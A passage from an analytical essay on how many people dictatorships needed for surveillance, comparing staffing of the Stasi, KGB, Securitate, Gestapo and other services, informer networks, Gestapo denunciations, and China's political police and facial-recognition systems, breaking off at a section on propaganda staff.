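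| Service and year | Population | Full-time staff | Residents per employee | Domestic staff | Residents per domestic employee | Quality of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi, East Germany, 1989 | 16.59 million | 91,015 | 182 | 71,000 | 230 | good |
| KGB, Soviet Union, about 1990 | 280 million | 500,000 | 560 | 200,000 | 1,400 | fair |
| Securitate, Romania, 1989 | 23.2 million | 38,700 | 600 | 15,300 | 1,500 | fair |
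| StB, Czechoslovakia, 1989 | 15.6 million | 13,000 | 1,200 | – | – | weak |
| SB, Poland, 1989 | 38 million | 24,300 | 1,560 | 23,000 | 1,650 | fair |
| DINA, Chile, 1975 | 10.3 million | 2,000 to 4,000 | 2,600 to 5,200 | – | – | weak |
| SAVAK, Iran, late 1970s | 35 million | 5,000 | 7,000 | – | – | weak |
| Gestapo, Germany, 1937 | 68 million | 7,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 9,700 | fair |

The Stasi is the best documented of these services, but also the least typical. Excluding troops, the other four communist services had one employee for every 1,200 to 1,650 residents. The Stasi had five to seven times as many employees per resident, so anyone who treats it as typical will greatly overestimate how many people a dictatorship needs.

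The Gestapo had even fewer staff relative to the population. It could also draw on the ordinary police and on denunciations from the public, which its staff total doesn't include. By 1944 it had about 32,000 employees, but many worked in occupied countries, so dividing Germany's population by that number would give a meaningless ratio.

The figures for Chile and Iran come from outsiders or former officials, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as they were for the Stasi. According to Gieseke, Western publications of the 1980s, relying on Western intelligence services, put the Stasi's staff at about 25,000, though it had already reached 75,000 by the end of 1980. Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, later said that Erich Mielke, the minister who ran the Stasi, had told him 35,000. Gieseke finds that hard to believe, since the ministry could hardly have set its own size without the leadership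 knowing. Journalists probably overestimated the size of Iran's SAVAK, writing in the 1970s of as many as 60,000 agents.

### Two ratios that need correcting

On 31 October 1989 the Stasi had 91,015 employees, or one for every 182 of East Germany's 16.59 million residents. People were leaving for the West, and using the lower population at the end of the year would make the ratio just under one per 181. Popular histories often give a ratio of one per 166, which comes from dividing 17 million people by 102,000 staff, but both numbers are too high.

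The figure of 102,000 Stasi staff probably counts the guard regiment twice. The total of 91,015 already includes the regiment's 11,426 members, and adding them again gives 102,441. Some accounts also quote 274,000 staff, but this is an estimate of everyone who served between 1950 and 1989. Dividing the population by it would wrongly give one staff member per 61 people.

The commonly cited ratio of KGB staff to population is too low by a factor of ten. In a widely read 1999 history of the Stasi, the journalist John Koehler gave the KGB 480,000 staff for 280 million people and calculated this as one per 5,830. The correct result is one per 583, or one per 560 if staff are rounded to 500,000. Many later writers have repeated that there was one KGB officer for every 5,000 or more people. This makes the KGB look as if it had fewer staff per person than the Gestapo of 1944, and the Stasi look as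 if it had 30 times as many per person as the KGB, when the Stasi's total staff per person was about three times the KGB's.

That comparison understates the Stasi's relative size because the KGB's total included around 220,000 border troops, while East Germany's border troops belonged to a different ministry. Perhaps 60,000 more KGB personnel belonged to signals and other military units. Excluding all these troops and the foreign intelligence officers leaves about 200,000 people, or one for every 1,400 Soviet residents.

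To compare the Stasi with the KGB on the same basis, we can subtract the guard regiment, about 5,100 passport controllers and a conventional figure of 3,300 for foreign intelligence headquarters. This leaves about 71,000 staff, or one for every 230 residents, which is about six times as many per resident as the KGB had. The multiple is three or six depending on whether the count includes soldiers, and the figure of 30 comes from a division error.

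Romania's total depends even more on whether soldiers are counted. About 23,400 of the Securitate's 38,700 people were in its security troops. With the troops included, the Securitate looks nearly as large relative to population as the KGB and much larger than the Polish service. Without them, it is close to both. Romania's rulers might have needed the troops against a crowd or a coup, but the troops did not open letters or question suspects.

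### What the Stasi's employees did

Gieseke reproduces an internal Stasi analysis from 1985 that divides the staff by job. Figures from the months when the Stasi was closing down confirm the proportions, so the table uses them to divide the total for October 1989.

| Job | Share of staff | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding and security | 22.0% | 20,000 |
| Typing, supplies and other administration | 21.6% | 19,700 |
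| Case officers | 15.0% | 13,700 |
| Technical work, radio and signals | 11.0% | 10,000 |
| Management | 8.9% | 8,100 |
| Passport control and searches for wanted people | 5.6% | 5,100 |
| Other operational work | 5.5% | 5,000 |
| Medical care, personnel, training and political education | 5.4% | 4,900 |
| Military operational work | 5.0% | 4,600 |

Gieseke counts 51% of the Stasi's staff as operational, broadly defined to include managers and technicians. Only 15%, or one for every 1,200 residents, handled cases and ran informers, the work closest to the popular image of a secret policeman. For each of these officers, the Stasi had about one and a half guards and nearly as many typists, drivers, cooks and clerks. It still applied its political requirements to everybody, from the kitchen help to the minister, and 81% of the staff belonged to the ruling party in 1987.

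The Stasi also organised its work into "lines", each covering one task at headquarters in Berlin and in the 15 district offices. Individual lines had surprisingly few staff. The line that intercepted mail had 2,192 officers in October 1989, 516 of them in Berlin, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. The line responsible for following people, background inquiries, searches and arrests had 4,469 full-time employees at the start of 1989. The line for churches, culture and the political opposition had almost 1,500, according to Stasi-Mediathek, and more than 200 of the 461 at headquarters ran informers. The line that watched the economy had 1,623, according to the notes to Stasi-Mediathek's *Dienstanweisung Nr. 1/84 über die Aufgaben der Diensteinheiten der Linie 26*, an order on telephone tapping.

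Those four lines together had fewer than 10,000 people, about 11% of the staff. Interrogators are harder to count, though the conventional figure is about 1,200. Staff who handled files and analysis are harder still to count, because they worked in many departments and the 1985 table has no category for them. Typing alone employed about 6,100 people, 6.7% of the staff, almost as many as the 6,700 who worked on intercepting mail or following people.

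These breakdowns affect any estimate of how much labour surveillance required. Replacing the staff listed under mail would have affected 2% of the payroll. But much of the support staff existed only to serve other employees, so a smaller service would have needed fewer canteens, doctors, drivers and personnel officers. Removing 10,000 operational jobs could therefore have removed several thousand support jobs as well, though the table does not show the exact number.

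### Growth from 1950 to 1989

The Stasi began with a few thousand people. The ratios below use approximate populations.

| End of year | Staff | Residents per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2,700 (estimate) | 6,800 |
| 1953 | 10,700 (estimate) | 1,700 |
| 1957 | 14,442 | 1,200 |
| 1961 | 19,130 | 890 |
| 1968 | 36,555 | 470 |
| 1975 | 59,514 | 280 |
| 1982 | 81,495 | 205 |
| 1989 (October) | 91,015 | 182 |

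Most of the increase was real, but part of it comes from changes in counting. The personnel department's totals leave out the guard regiment until 1963, when it had 4,617 members, and full-time informers until 1986, when there were 3,553. Without either group, the total for 1989 would be about 77,500, which is four times the figure for 1961 instead of nearly five.

East Germany eventually had the largest secret police service in the region, but in the early 1950s it had only 0.6 officers per thousand citizens, the lowest rate of Thomson's six countries. Poland had the highest, at 1.4. By 1989 East Germany had about 5.5 per thousand and Poland, on the conventional figure, a little over 0.6. The two countries had the same kind of party, the same Soviet advisers and very similar organisation charts, so neither communism nor Soviet influence can explain the difference.

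### Why it grew

The timing of the Stasi's growth does not fit the simplest explanation, that threats to the regime grew. The Berlin Wall closed the main escape route to the West in 1961 and should have made the Stasi's work easier, yet hiring continued. Staff numbers grew fastest between 1968 and 1982, rising by 123%. For much of that period, relations with West Germany were improving and other countries were recognising East Germany as a state.

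Gieseke points out that better relations between the two German states also created work for the Stasi. After their treaty of 1972, Western diplomats and journalists moved to East Berlin and many more visitors crossed the border. The Stasi regarded all of them as possible spies, and its counter-espionage department grew from 256 people in 1968 to 988 in 1982. A more confident government might not have treated this increased contact with the West as a threat.

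A second explanation is that the Stasi expanded because it could, as bureaucracies do. It drew up its own plans within general growth targets, and the state planning commission had to give its requests priority. From 1965 its departments wrote long-term staffing programmes and received generous numbers of new posts. The growth of individual departments gives this explanation some support:

| Department | Growth, 1968 to 1982 |
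|---|---|
| Personnel administration | 406% |
| Weapons and chemical service | 315% |
| Government communications | 308% |
| Counter-espionage | 286% |
| Telephone tapping | 271% |
| Bodyguards | 135% |
| All staff | 123% |
| Economy | 106% |
| Churches, culture and opposition | 78% |

The department that managed the staff grew five times as fast as the one that watched dissidents. These figures cover only headquarters, and Gieseke thinks the districts may have put more of their new staff into domestic surveillance. Counter-espionage and telephone tapping also grew quickly, which fits the first explanation better.

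The third possibility is a change of method. In the 1950s the Stasi relied heavily on arrests. According to Stasi-Mediathek, it seized about 1,200 supposed Western agents in three large operations between 1953 and 1955, and courts sent at least ten people to their deaths. Later it preferred to wear opponents down by secretly wrecking their careers, friendships and confidence. This took far more labour than a trial but attracted less attention abroad, at a time when the government wanted recognition and trade. Gieseke treats the link to staffing as a hypothesis. He found only vague references in the files to a "high need" for staff, and the surge began in 1968, before détente had properly started.

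Prevention also has no obvious end point. Suess (2009), in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, reports that many Stasi officers in the 1980s knew they could not contain discontent while its causes remained. They tried to tackle the causes themselves, including economic failures, and so took on more and more of the state's work.

In Thomson's explanation, a secret police force protects rulers but can also turn on them. Stalin had two successive heads of his service executed. Rulers who trust one another can supervise the service together, so they can risk letting it grow. After Stalin's death in 1953, Walter Ulbricht and his allies purged their rivals in East Germany and stayed in charge. Poland changed leaders in 1956, and its divided elite cut back its secret police.

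To test this, Thomson compared staffing changes after 1953 in countries where Stalinist leaders lost power with those in countries where they stayed in power. *Watching the Watchers* reports that countries that had replaced their leaders ended up with significantly smaller services, though Thomson acknowledges that there are few cases and gaps in the data. The sources classify Bulgaria differently. The summary of *Watching the Watchers* lists it among the countries whose leadership fell into turmoil, while von Kumberg's 2024 review of the book, *Thomson, Henry. Watching the Watchers*, groups it with East Germany and Romania as a country where a united elite kept order with a large service. Romania is also hard to classify if we leave out its troops, because that makes its service about as dense as Poland's.

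Thomson's account better explains why East Germany and Poland diverged than why the Stasi grew when it did. Roughly half of the Stasi's final staff came from growth between 1968 and 1982, long after the struggles of the 1950s. Growth dipped in 1971, when Honecker replaced Ulbricht, but recovered fully the next year. A united leadership may have made the growth possible, and new tasks and bureaucratic habit may have driven it.

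Eventually, money and people ran short. In January 1983 Mielke ordered a freeze on new posts, citing the economy, cuts to planned funds and the small number of young people reaching working age. Mielke, who employed more than 80,000 people, added that a large staff was itself a security risk. Rulers have the same worry about depending on many people. His order had little effect at first. Staff growth fell from about 4% a year to under 2%, and stopped only in 1987.

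### Did larger services kill less?

Countries with more secret police might have fewer political killings if surveillance replaces violence. The best-known work on this question is Greitens's *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), which covers Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines in detail and Iraq, East Germany and Chile more briefly. She argues that a secret police service's design determines how violent it is.

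In her account, a new ruler has to decide whether a coup or a popular uprising is the greater danger. One who fears a coup splits the security forces into rival agencies and recruits from a narrow group he trusts, much as Quinlivan found in Iraq and Syria. These agencies compete, share little information and know few people outside their own group, so they cannot tell who is dangerous and hurt many people who are not. A ruler who is more afraid of the public builds a single service and recruits widely. That service learns more, and its agents have reasons to use "surveillance and targeted pre-emption" instead of violence (quoted in *Dictatorships and the coercive dilemma*, 2017). *Secret police organizations and state repression* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2023) cites several other studies in which better information let rulers single out opponents and rely less on indiscriminate violence.

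Greitens's *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016) tries to explain why some regimes killed far more people than others. It reports that Brazil's military government killed 18 people a year and Argentina's killed 1,280. Since Brazil had about four times as many people, an individual's risk of being killed was well over 200 times as high in Argentina.

None of this directly tests the effect of size. A ruler could employ 100,000 people in five rival agencies, or far fewer in a unified service that recruits broadly. Size and design are probably somewhat related, because a service that recruits only from the ruler's relatives can't grow very large. But Greitens's findings could be right even if adding staff to a given service didn't change the number of deaths.

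East Germany fits the idea that larger services kill less. The Stasi was most brutal in its first decade, when it had fewer than 20,000 people, and it rarely killed anyone in the 1980s, when it had more than 75,000. In Chile, DINA had at most 4,000 people, and the regime killed about 3,000. But more than half of those killings took place in the last months of 1973, before DINA formally existed, when soldiers and police from several forces were rounding people up. That supports Greitens's point about fragmented forces more than any claim about staff numbers.

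Poland is a counterexample. Its service was the densest of Thomson's six in the early 1950s, when it was also at its deadliest, and it later became smaller and less violent. East Germany's service also became less violent over those decades, but it grew. Stalin's death may have reduced the killing in both countries, regardless of staffing. The Soviet Union is another counterexample, and shows that an efficient service can kill on a large scale if its ruler wants it to. In 1937 and 1938 its secret police, a centralised service with plenty of informers, executed around 680,000 people on Stalin's orders.

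In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Risa Brooks doubts that rulers face so stark a choice. Egypt's Hosni Mubarak avoided coups for three decades by striking a bargain with the army rather than splitting his forces, and some communist governments avoided them through centralised security services and close party supervision. She also questions treating soldiers and secret police as the same kind of actor. Joseph Wright notes in the same roundtable that nearly all of Greitens's cases were dictatorships that gave way peacefully to democracy, which most dictatorships have not done. Regimes that ended in bloodshed might show a different pattern.

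Brooks accepts the central finding, however, and concludes from it that a lack of visible violence may mean repression is working well. Brutality can also create the opposition it is supposed to crush. In Syria, which had several competing services, security forces abused a group of teenagers over anti-government graffiti in March 2011, and the resulting anger helped start a mass uprising.

Secret police are of limited use against huge crowds, so rulers have good reason to fear protests that grow that large. During the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian one of 1956, communist leaders called in Soviet troops because they feared that their own soldiers would refuse to act, according to Thomson. A large secret police force that works to prevent protests makes it less likely that a ruler will have to order soldiers to act against a crowd. The ruler then depends on tens of thousands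 of clerks, guards and case officers, whose work is much easier to live with than shooting at people. This arrangement lasted in East Germany for 36 years after the uprising. When it failed in the autumn of 1989, the Stasi had more employees than at the end of any previous year.

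## Informers, denunciations and surveillance technology

Only about 13,700 of the Stasi's 91,015 employees handled cases, too few to watch every church group, factory canteen and student hostel in East Germany. So the Stasi used informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on the people around them. Estimates of the number of informers range from about 110,000 to more than two million, mostly because authors differ in whom they count.

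### How many informers the Stasi had

According to the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, the Stasi had about 189,000 informers by 1989. Older books usually give 173,000 or 174,000. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported the higher total when the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs published it.

The two totals cover different groups. Stasi-Mediathek divides the 189,000 informers into 173,000 who worked for the Stasi's domestic security units, 13,400 in East Germany and 1,550 in West Germany who worked for its foreign intelligence service, and about 1,000 others. The smaller total, which the encyclopedia article *Unofficial collaborator* gives as 173,081 at the end of 1988, is therefore the better measure of how closely the Stasi watched East Germans.

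Even the 173,081 include people who did little or no spying. About 33,000 were "societal collaborators", whose loyalty to the state was public knowledge and whom the Stasi did not normally use against its opponents. Excluding them leaves about 140,000. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives a similar figure, 142,000, for the 1980s. Another 30,000 or so, by the usual count, mainly lent the Stasi flats and addresses for secret meetings, which leaves about 110,000. Only around 3,900 were informers in contact with suspected enemies, the category the Stasi valued most.

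| Total | Who is counted | Residents per informer |
|---|---|---|
| about 110,000 | people whose main task was to report | 151 |
| 142,000 | also those who lent flats and addresses | 117 |
| 173,081 | also societal collaborators | 96 |
| 189,000 | also informers for foreign intelligence | 88 |
| about 2.55 million | also occasional sources | 6.5 |

The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk challenged the figure of 189,000 informers in 2013. Some people may have been counted twice, because they had more than one cover name or belonged to more than one category, and many never reported anything. In 1987 the Stasi archived the records of nearly 10,000 inactive informers. Officers had recruitment targets, which probably gave them a reason to keep useless informers registered.

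The Stasi's 91,015 staff and 173,081 informers add up to 264,096 people, or one in 63 residents. This is a fair count of everyone who worked for the Stasi in some capacity, including its cooks and the people who lent it their flats. The case officers and the 110,000 informers who reported to them alone made up one in 134 residents.

The highest estimates of Stasi informers include people who helped only occasionally. *Costs of Government Surveillance* (Malfetano, 2024) quotes the best known, one informer for every 6.5 citizens, from Koehler's history of the Stasi. That would be about 2.55 million people, more than the ruling party's 2.3 million members and about four times the 620,000 people Stasi-Mediathek estimates were informers at some point between 1950 and 1989.

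The Stasi questioned caretakers, neighbours and factory managers who had no agreement with it. There may have been hundreds of thousands of them over the years, and many may not have felt able to refuse to answer.

### The work of running informers

The Stasi had 173,081 informers and 13,700 case officers, or about 13 informers per officer. This is only a rough average, since some case officers ran none and some trusted informers supervised small groups of others. If each informer met his officer once a month, an officer with 13 informers would have had 156 meetings a year to arrange, hold in secret and write up. Informers extended an officer's reach but also took up his time, so the Stasi could not have enlarged its network much without hiring more officers.

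Officers also had to keep finding new informers. According to Stasi-Mediathek, informers served an average of six to ten years or longer, so maintaining a network of 173,000 would have required roughly 17,000 to 29,000 recruits a year. These lengths of service are consistent with the lifetime total of 620,000. If each person served eight years, there would have been an average of about 125,000 informers over the four decades, which is plausible for a network that started small and later exceeded 200,000.

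According to Lichter and colleagues, Stasi officers chose nearly all the recruits themselves and generally turned volunteers away. Most recruits agreed out of political conviction, fewer for money or advantage, and very few because of blackmail. More than half belonged to the ruling party, though only about one party member in twenty was an informer. People could refuse, and many who did seem to have suffered little for it. Recruitment on this scale therefore gave tens of thousands of people a year a chance to refuse, but the Stasi still found enough informers.

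The Stasi's informer network peaked before its staff did. Stasi-Mediathek extrapolates from incomplete records that the Stasi had more than 200,000 informers in the mid-1970s, when it had about 60,000 employees, or more than three informers per employee. By the end of the 1980s it had about two per employee. Informers did not remove the Stasi's need to hire, since it added some 30,000 staff over its last 15 years while the number of informers stayed level or fell.

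Comparisons with other communist countries are unreliable because their security services kept different kinds of records. Writers usually put the number of informers in Poland in the late 1980s at about 90,000, or one for every 420 residents. For Romania, they often cite more than 400,000 registered informers, of whom about 137,000 were active. Informers would have been more common in Romania than in East Germany by the first figure, but little more than half as common by the second.

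### What informers did to trust

Informers can weaken an opposition without reporting anything. Someone who suspects that one of his friends works for the secret police is less likely to propose a protest to any of them, and people who cannot talk openly find it hard to act together. Historians of East Germany have long described this effect. Lichter and colleagues tried to measure whether it outlasted the regime.

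Simply comparing places with many and few informers could be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited most heavily where people were already discontented or where important industries were. The economists therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. These counties could have similar economies and the same national policies but different numbers of informers, because the government in Berlin made nearly all political decisions while the Stasi's district offices had a good deal of freedom in how they watched their territory. The government had also drawn the districts hurriedly and unsystematically in 1952.

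Lichter and colleagues compared such neighbours, predicting each county's informer density from the density in the rest of its district. This isolates the differences that came from district offices' habits. In the 1980s, informers made up 0.38% of the average county's population, and the share ranged from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties. The outcomes came from a survey that had followed East Germans since June 1990, and the economists assigned people to the county where they had lived before the Wall fell.

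An increase of one standard deviation in informer density (0.14 percentage points) lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations in surveys from 2003 and 2008. It also reduced cooperative behaviour by 0.18 standard deviations on one measure. Monthly income was 84 euros lower, and people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were less likely to become self-employed or to take an interest in politics. Lichter and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021 with the same main finding.

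The effect on trust is small for any one person: it would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 46th percentile. Still, it is surprising to find any effect 15 to 20 years after the Stasi had gone. If the effects grew in proportion to the density of informers, an average county would have lost nearly 230 euros per person per month compared with a county that had no informers. But every county had informers, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

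The results depend on little else having changed at district borders, which is a reasonable assumption but hard to prove. A zealous Stasi district chief may have worked alongside an equally zealous party secretary, who could have blocked careers or driven out talented people by other means. The economists tested several alternative explanations. Their estimates grew when they compared only neighbouring counties with a shared history, which counts against older regional differences as the explanation.

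### Denunciations to the Gestapo

The Gestapo had about 32,000 staff in 1944, far fewer per resident than the Stasi. Its Würzburg office had about 28 officials for a region of 840,000 people, or one for every 30,000. The Gestapo also ran informers, many of them in what remained of the Communist and Socialist parties, but no reliable national count exists. Many historians think denunciations by the public made up for the small staff.

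The evidence comes from local case files, because the Gestapo destroyed most of its records and only a few offices' files survived in bulk. Later histories usually quote the percentages below.

| Historian | Files | Share begun by denunciation |
|---|---|---|
| Reinhard Mann | 825 cases of all kinds, Düsseldorf | 26% |
| Robert Gellately | 175 cases about relations with Jews, Würzburg | 57% |
| Klaus-Michael Mallmann and Gerhard Paul | cases of insulting the regime, Saarbrücken | well over 80% |
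| Eric Johnson | Jewish and non-Jewish suspects, Krefeld | about a quarter to two-fifths |

Much of the variation comes from the type of offence. The Gestapo was unlikely to learn of private acts, such as insulting Hitler at home or a love affair between a Jew and a non-Jew, unless somebody reported them. Officers could work through a Communist cell by arresting one member and forcing him to name others. Historians who sample files about gossip will therefore find more denunciations than those who sample files about organised resistance, which show more detective work and torture.

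In *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), Gellately concluded that the system could not have worked without the public's cooperation, and that Germans had largely policed one another. Mallmann and Paul went further in attacking the Gestapo's reputation for being everywhere, which they considered largely propaganda that historians had accepted. They described an overworked, mostly desk-bound office that reacted to the information it received.

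Johnson objected in *Nazi Terror* (1999) that this picture put too little blame on the Gestapo. Its officers ignored or dropped many complaints about ordinary Germans and concentrated on Jews, Communists and others the regime had marked as enemies. They used informers, raids and torture against those groups, and were very effective. In his view, a small staff was enough because the Gestapo left most people alone.

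The percentages cannot settle this dispute because they give every file equal weight, however much work it took. Suppose that 60 of 100 cases began with a denunciation and took a day each, while the other 40 began with the Gestapo's own inquiries and took ten days each. Denunciations would account for 60% of the cases but only 13% of the work. Johnson's account of the priorities could then be right even if Gellately's percentages held everywhere.

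Denunciations also gave the Gestapo information it did not want, such as complaints about noisy neighbours and unfaithful husbands, which its staff then had to read. In Mann's sample, 37% of denouncers seem to have been settling private conflicts and only 24% to have acted out of loyalty to the regime. The motives of the rest are unclear. The Stasi preferred informers it had chosen itself, which gave it more control over what it learned, but it needed far more staff to do this.

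A low staff count can therefore obscure how heavily a police force depends on the public. If Germans had stopped denouncing one another, the Gestapo would have missed much of what people did at home. Germans continued, probably because the regime was popular for much of its rule and because denouncers could benefit personally. A less popular government with the same number of police might have learned much less.

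### China's political police and their helpers

Unlike Germany in the 1930s, China has facial recognition, hundreds of millions of cameras, and mobile phones that show the police where their owners are. It is therefore the obvious place to look for a reduction in the number of people a regime needs. Its political police are very few. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024) estimates that the police units responsible for political cases have 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people.

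China does not publish the number of police who do political work. Pei estimated it at 60,000 to 100,000 by assuming that they make up 3% to 5% of a national force of about 2 million, based on a few localities that had disclosed their numbers. The share was 2.4% in the city of Puyang in 1993 and 5.7% in a district of Urumqi in 2012. Those two percentages would give a national total of 48,000 to 114,000, so Pei's estimate is probably the right order of magnitude but no more precise than that.

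Pei compares this with one Stasi employee for every 165 people, a ratio that slightly overstates the Stasi's size relative to the population and includes its guards and cooks. A fairer comparison is with the Stasi's case officers, who numbered one for every 1,200 residents. China still has 12 to 19 times as many residents per political police officer. Some of that gap exists because the Chinese figure leaves out the Ministry of State Security, which also spies on people inside the country, and ordinary police stations, whose officers do much of the routine surveillance under the political units' direction.

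China's political police units had about 40,000 officers in the early 1950s, roughly 10% of the police at the time. They were already few for such a large population decades before facial recognition, so technology cannot be the main reason they are few today. Pei attributes their small number to the Communist Party, which has branches in villages, universities and state companies and can ask their members to keep watch.

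| Group | Number | Residents per person |
|---|---|---|
| Political police | 60,000 to 100,000 | 14,000 to 23,000 |
| "Special intelligence personnel", hired by the police (2022) | 560,000 | 2,500 |
| "Eyes and ears", run by local police | 830,000 to 1.2 million | 1,200 to 1,700 |
| General informants | 9.8 to 15.4 million | 91 to 143 |

The estimate of general informants comes from China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), and the figures for the two groups of police informants come from a summary of Pei's work by Chinascope. Pei extrapolated all of these numbers from local government yearbooks.

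General informants make up 0.7% to 1.1% of China's population, and the Stasi's 173,081 informers were 1.04% of East Germany's. The two networks are less comparable than these shares suggest, because many of China's general informants resemble the Stasi's societal collaborators more than its spies. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of the information they supply concerns people such as dissidents or followers of the banned Falun Gong movement. The rest is about what is going on in society, and local party branches seem to do most of the recruiting.

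The informants whom the police recruit are a closer match. They number about 1.4 to 1.8 million, or 0.10% to 0.13% of the population, a tenth of the East German share. In a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10% of informants infiltrated gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40% watched places such as stations and shopping malls, and half simply passed on what they heard.

China also pays people to watch neighbourhoods. Since the 2010s local governments have divided cities and villages into "grids" of roughly 1,000 people, each with an attendant who patrols it and uses a phone app to report problems, from blocked drains to protests. At one attendant per grid, the whole country would need about 1.4 million. During the pandemic, Chinese media gave a total of around 4.5 million, which presumably includes part-time workers and people with other duties.

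### Why Pei thinks the system still needs people

Pei accepts that technology has made the Chinese police more capable than the Stasi. He told Cheung that if someone flies from Beijing to Shanghai, the police there know where that person is as soon as they switch on their phone. But he claims that the technology has added to what the workforce can do without replacing it. Cameras and phones mostly record what people do in public, and people can avoid them by wearing a mask or wrapping a phone in foil. It is much harder to avoid a colleague who might be an informant.

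Close surveillance takes many people. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. At that rate, 100,000 political police could watch 20,000 people if they did nothing else. Pei estimates that the two main watchlists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million names, so the political police could watch fewer than 0.3% of those listed at once. Neighbourhood committees, ordinary officers and volunteers have to deal with the rest. Pei thinks an economic crisis that added another 1% of the population to the lists could overwhelm the system.

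The equipment needs workers to maintain it. Dust stops facial recognition cameras from working, so somebody has to clean them constantly, and linked databases often break down. Local governments pay about 85% of domestic security costs, and Pei expects shrinking budgets to affect the technology first.

Pei's evidence is better on people than on technology. Yearbooks record how many informants a county recruited and how many meetings it held, but little about what a database found, and Pei acknowledges that outsiders know very little about how the surveillance technology works. Much of his local evidence also dates from the 1990s and 2000s. Some of the ways of evading surveillance that he mentions may already work less well, since Chinese companies adapted facial recognition to masks during the pandemic.

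### Facial recognition and police hiring

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that the technology replaces some police. It combines news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition systems. It tracks each prefecture, an administrative area between a province and a county, quarter by quarter.

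Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial recognition technology. When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. It is hard to tell whether the systems work, because the police buy them where they expect trouble. Comparing places with and without the technology might make facial recognition look like a cause of protests.

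Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, some kinds of weather make people in a prefecture more likely to protest too, and the police do not control the weather. The economists tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. A stock one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and cameras reduced it by about half. Systems that hospitals, banks and schools had bought made no clear difference, and neither did cameras alone.

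This evidence is clever but indirect. Although the weather was random, the places that had bought the most technology may have differed from others in ways the data do not capture. The reduction of a quarter is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis and somewhat stronger in others. *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) reports that the economists "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

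The average prefecture in the study hired about 59 police a year. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired significantly fewer a year later, and a larger share of their new hires had desk jobs instead of patrols. This is consistent with cameras taking over some of the watching and leaving people to interpret the results.

However, a fall in police hiring does not necessarily mean that software replaced officers. A department that has spent its budget on software may have less money for recruits, whether or not the software does their work. The hiring data also seem incomplete. At 59 recruits per prefecture, China would hire about 20,000 police a year, or 1% of the force. If officers served for 30 years, it would need about 67,000 a year just to replace those who left. The study also excludes grid attendants and informants, whose numbers could have grown while police hiring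 fell.

The number of police nationwide rose from 1.6 million in 2002 to 2 million in 2011, according to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), and Pei puts the current number at about 2 million. If both figures are right, the force stopped growing at about the time facial recognition spread. But the figures are rounded, and they exclude the auxiliary police whom local governments hire on contract.

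Pei disagrees with Beraja and colleagues less than it first appears. Cameras can reduce a police department's need for patrols while it still depends on neighbours to learn what people say indoors. Pei describes the whole workforce, most of which is outside the police, while Beraja and colleagues' hiring result concerns a small change in one part of it. Both cover a period before today's AI systems, which can read messages and transcribe conversations as well as match faces.

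Later research has seldom measured staffing. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six AI systems for policing, surveillance and military targeting, from American licence-plate readers to a Chinese platform that combines data on the people of Xinjiang. They write that AI dramatically reduces the labour surveillance requires, but they take this claim from earlier work. They themselves compare how governments designed, bought and supervised the systems.

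In Xinjiang, the government recruited heavily for security jobs while it introduced new surveillance technology. If the region had had as many police per person as the rest of China in 2007, it would have had 28,600. Its rate was more likely 60% to 80% of the national one, according to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, which would mean about 17,000 to 23,000 police. In the year from August 2016, as the government was building its data platform, the region advertised around 100,000 security jobs, according to the figure usually quoted from the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold. Many were for auxiliaries at small street-corner police posts. This does not show that the technology created the jobs, because they may not all have been filled and the government wanted to control an entire population rather than a short list of suspects. But the platform did add to officers'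 work by flagging people for them to visit and question.

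## Propaganda and censorship staff

Rulers who monitor what people say usually also try to shape what they read and hear, and they can do this with a small central staff. In 1939 Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry had about 2,000 employees for a country of nearly 80 million, or one for every 40,000 residents. The ministry did not need staff to write Germany's newspapers because thousands of journalists already did.

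Propaganda and censorship require people to decide on a message, turn it into articles or broadcasts, distribute them, check what everyone else publishes and find out how the public responds. Different people did these jobs in different systems.

| Job | Nazi Germany | Soviet Union | China, online | Russia's Internet Research Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the line | propaganda ministry | Communist Party leadership | party propaganda departments | managers, in written briefs |
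| Producing material | journalists, broadcasters, film-makers | journalists and writers in state media | officials in ordinary government offices | salaried writers and designers |
| Distributing it | newspapers, radio, cinemas | state press and broadcasters | government sites and commercial platforms | social media and its own news sites |
| Checking what others publish | editors, then the ministry | editors, then the censors of Glavlit | staff of internet companies | no power to do so |
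| Watching the response | ministry's regional offices, SS intelligence service | party offices, newspapers' letters departments | "public opinion analysts" | data analysts |

### Goebbels's ministry and the German press

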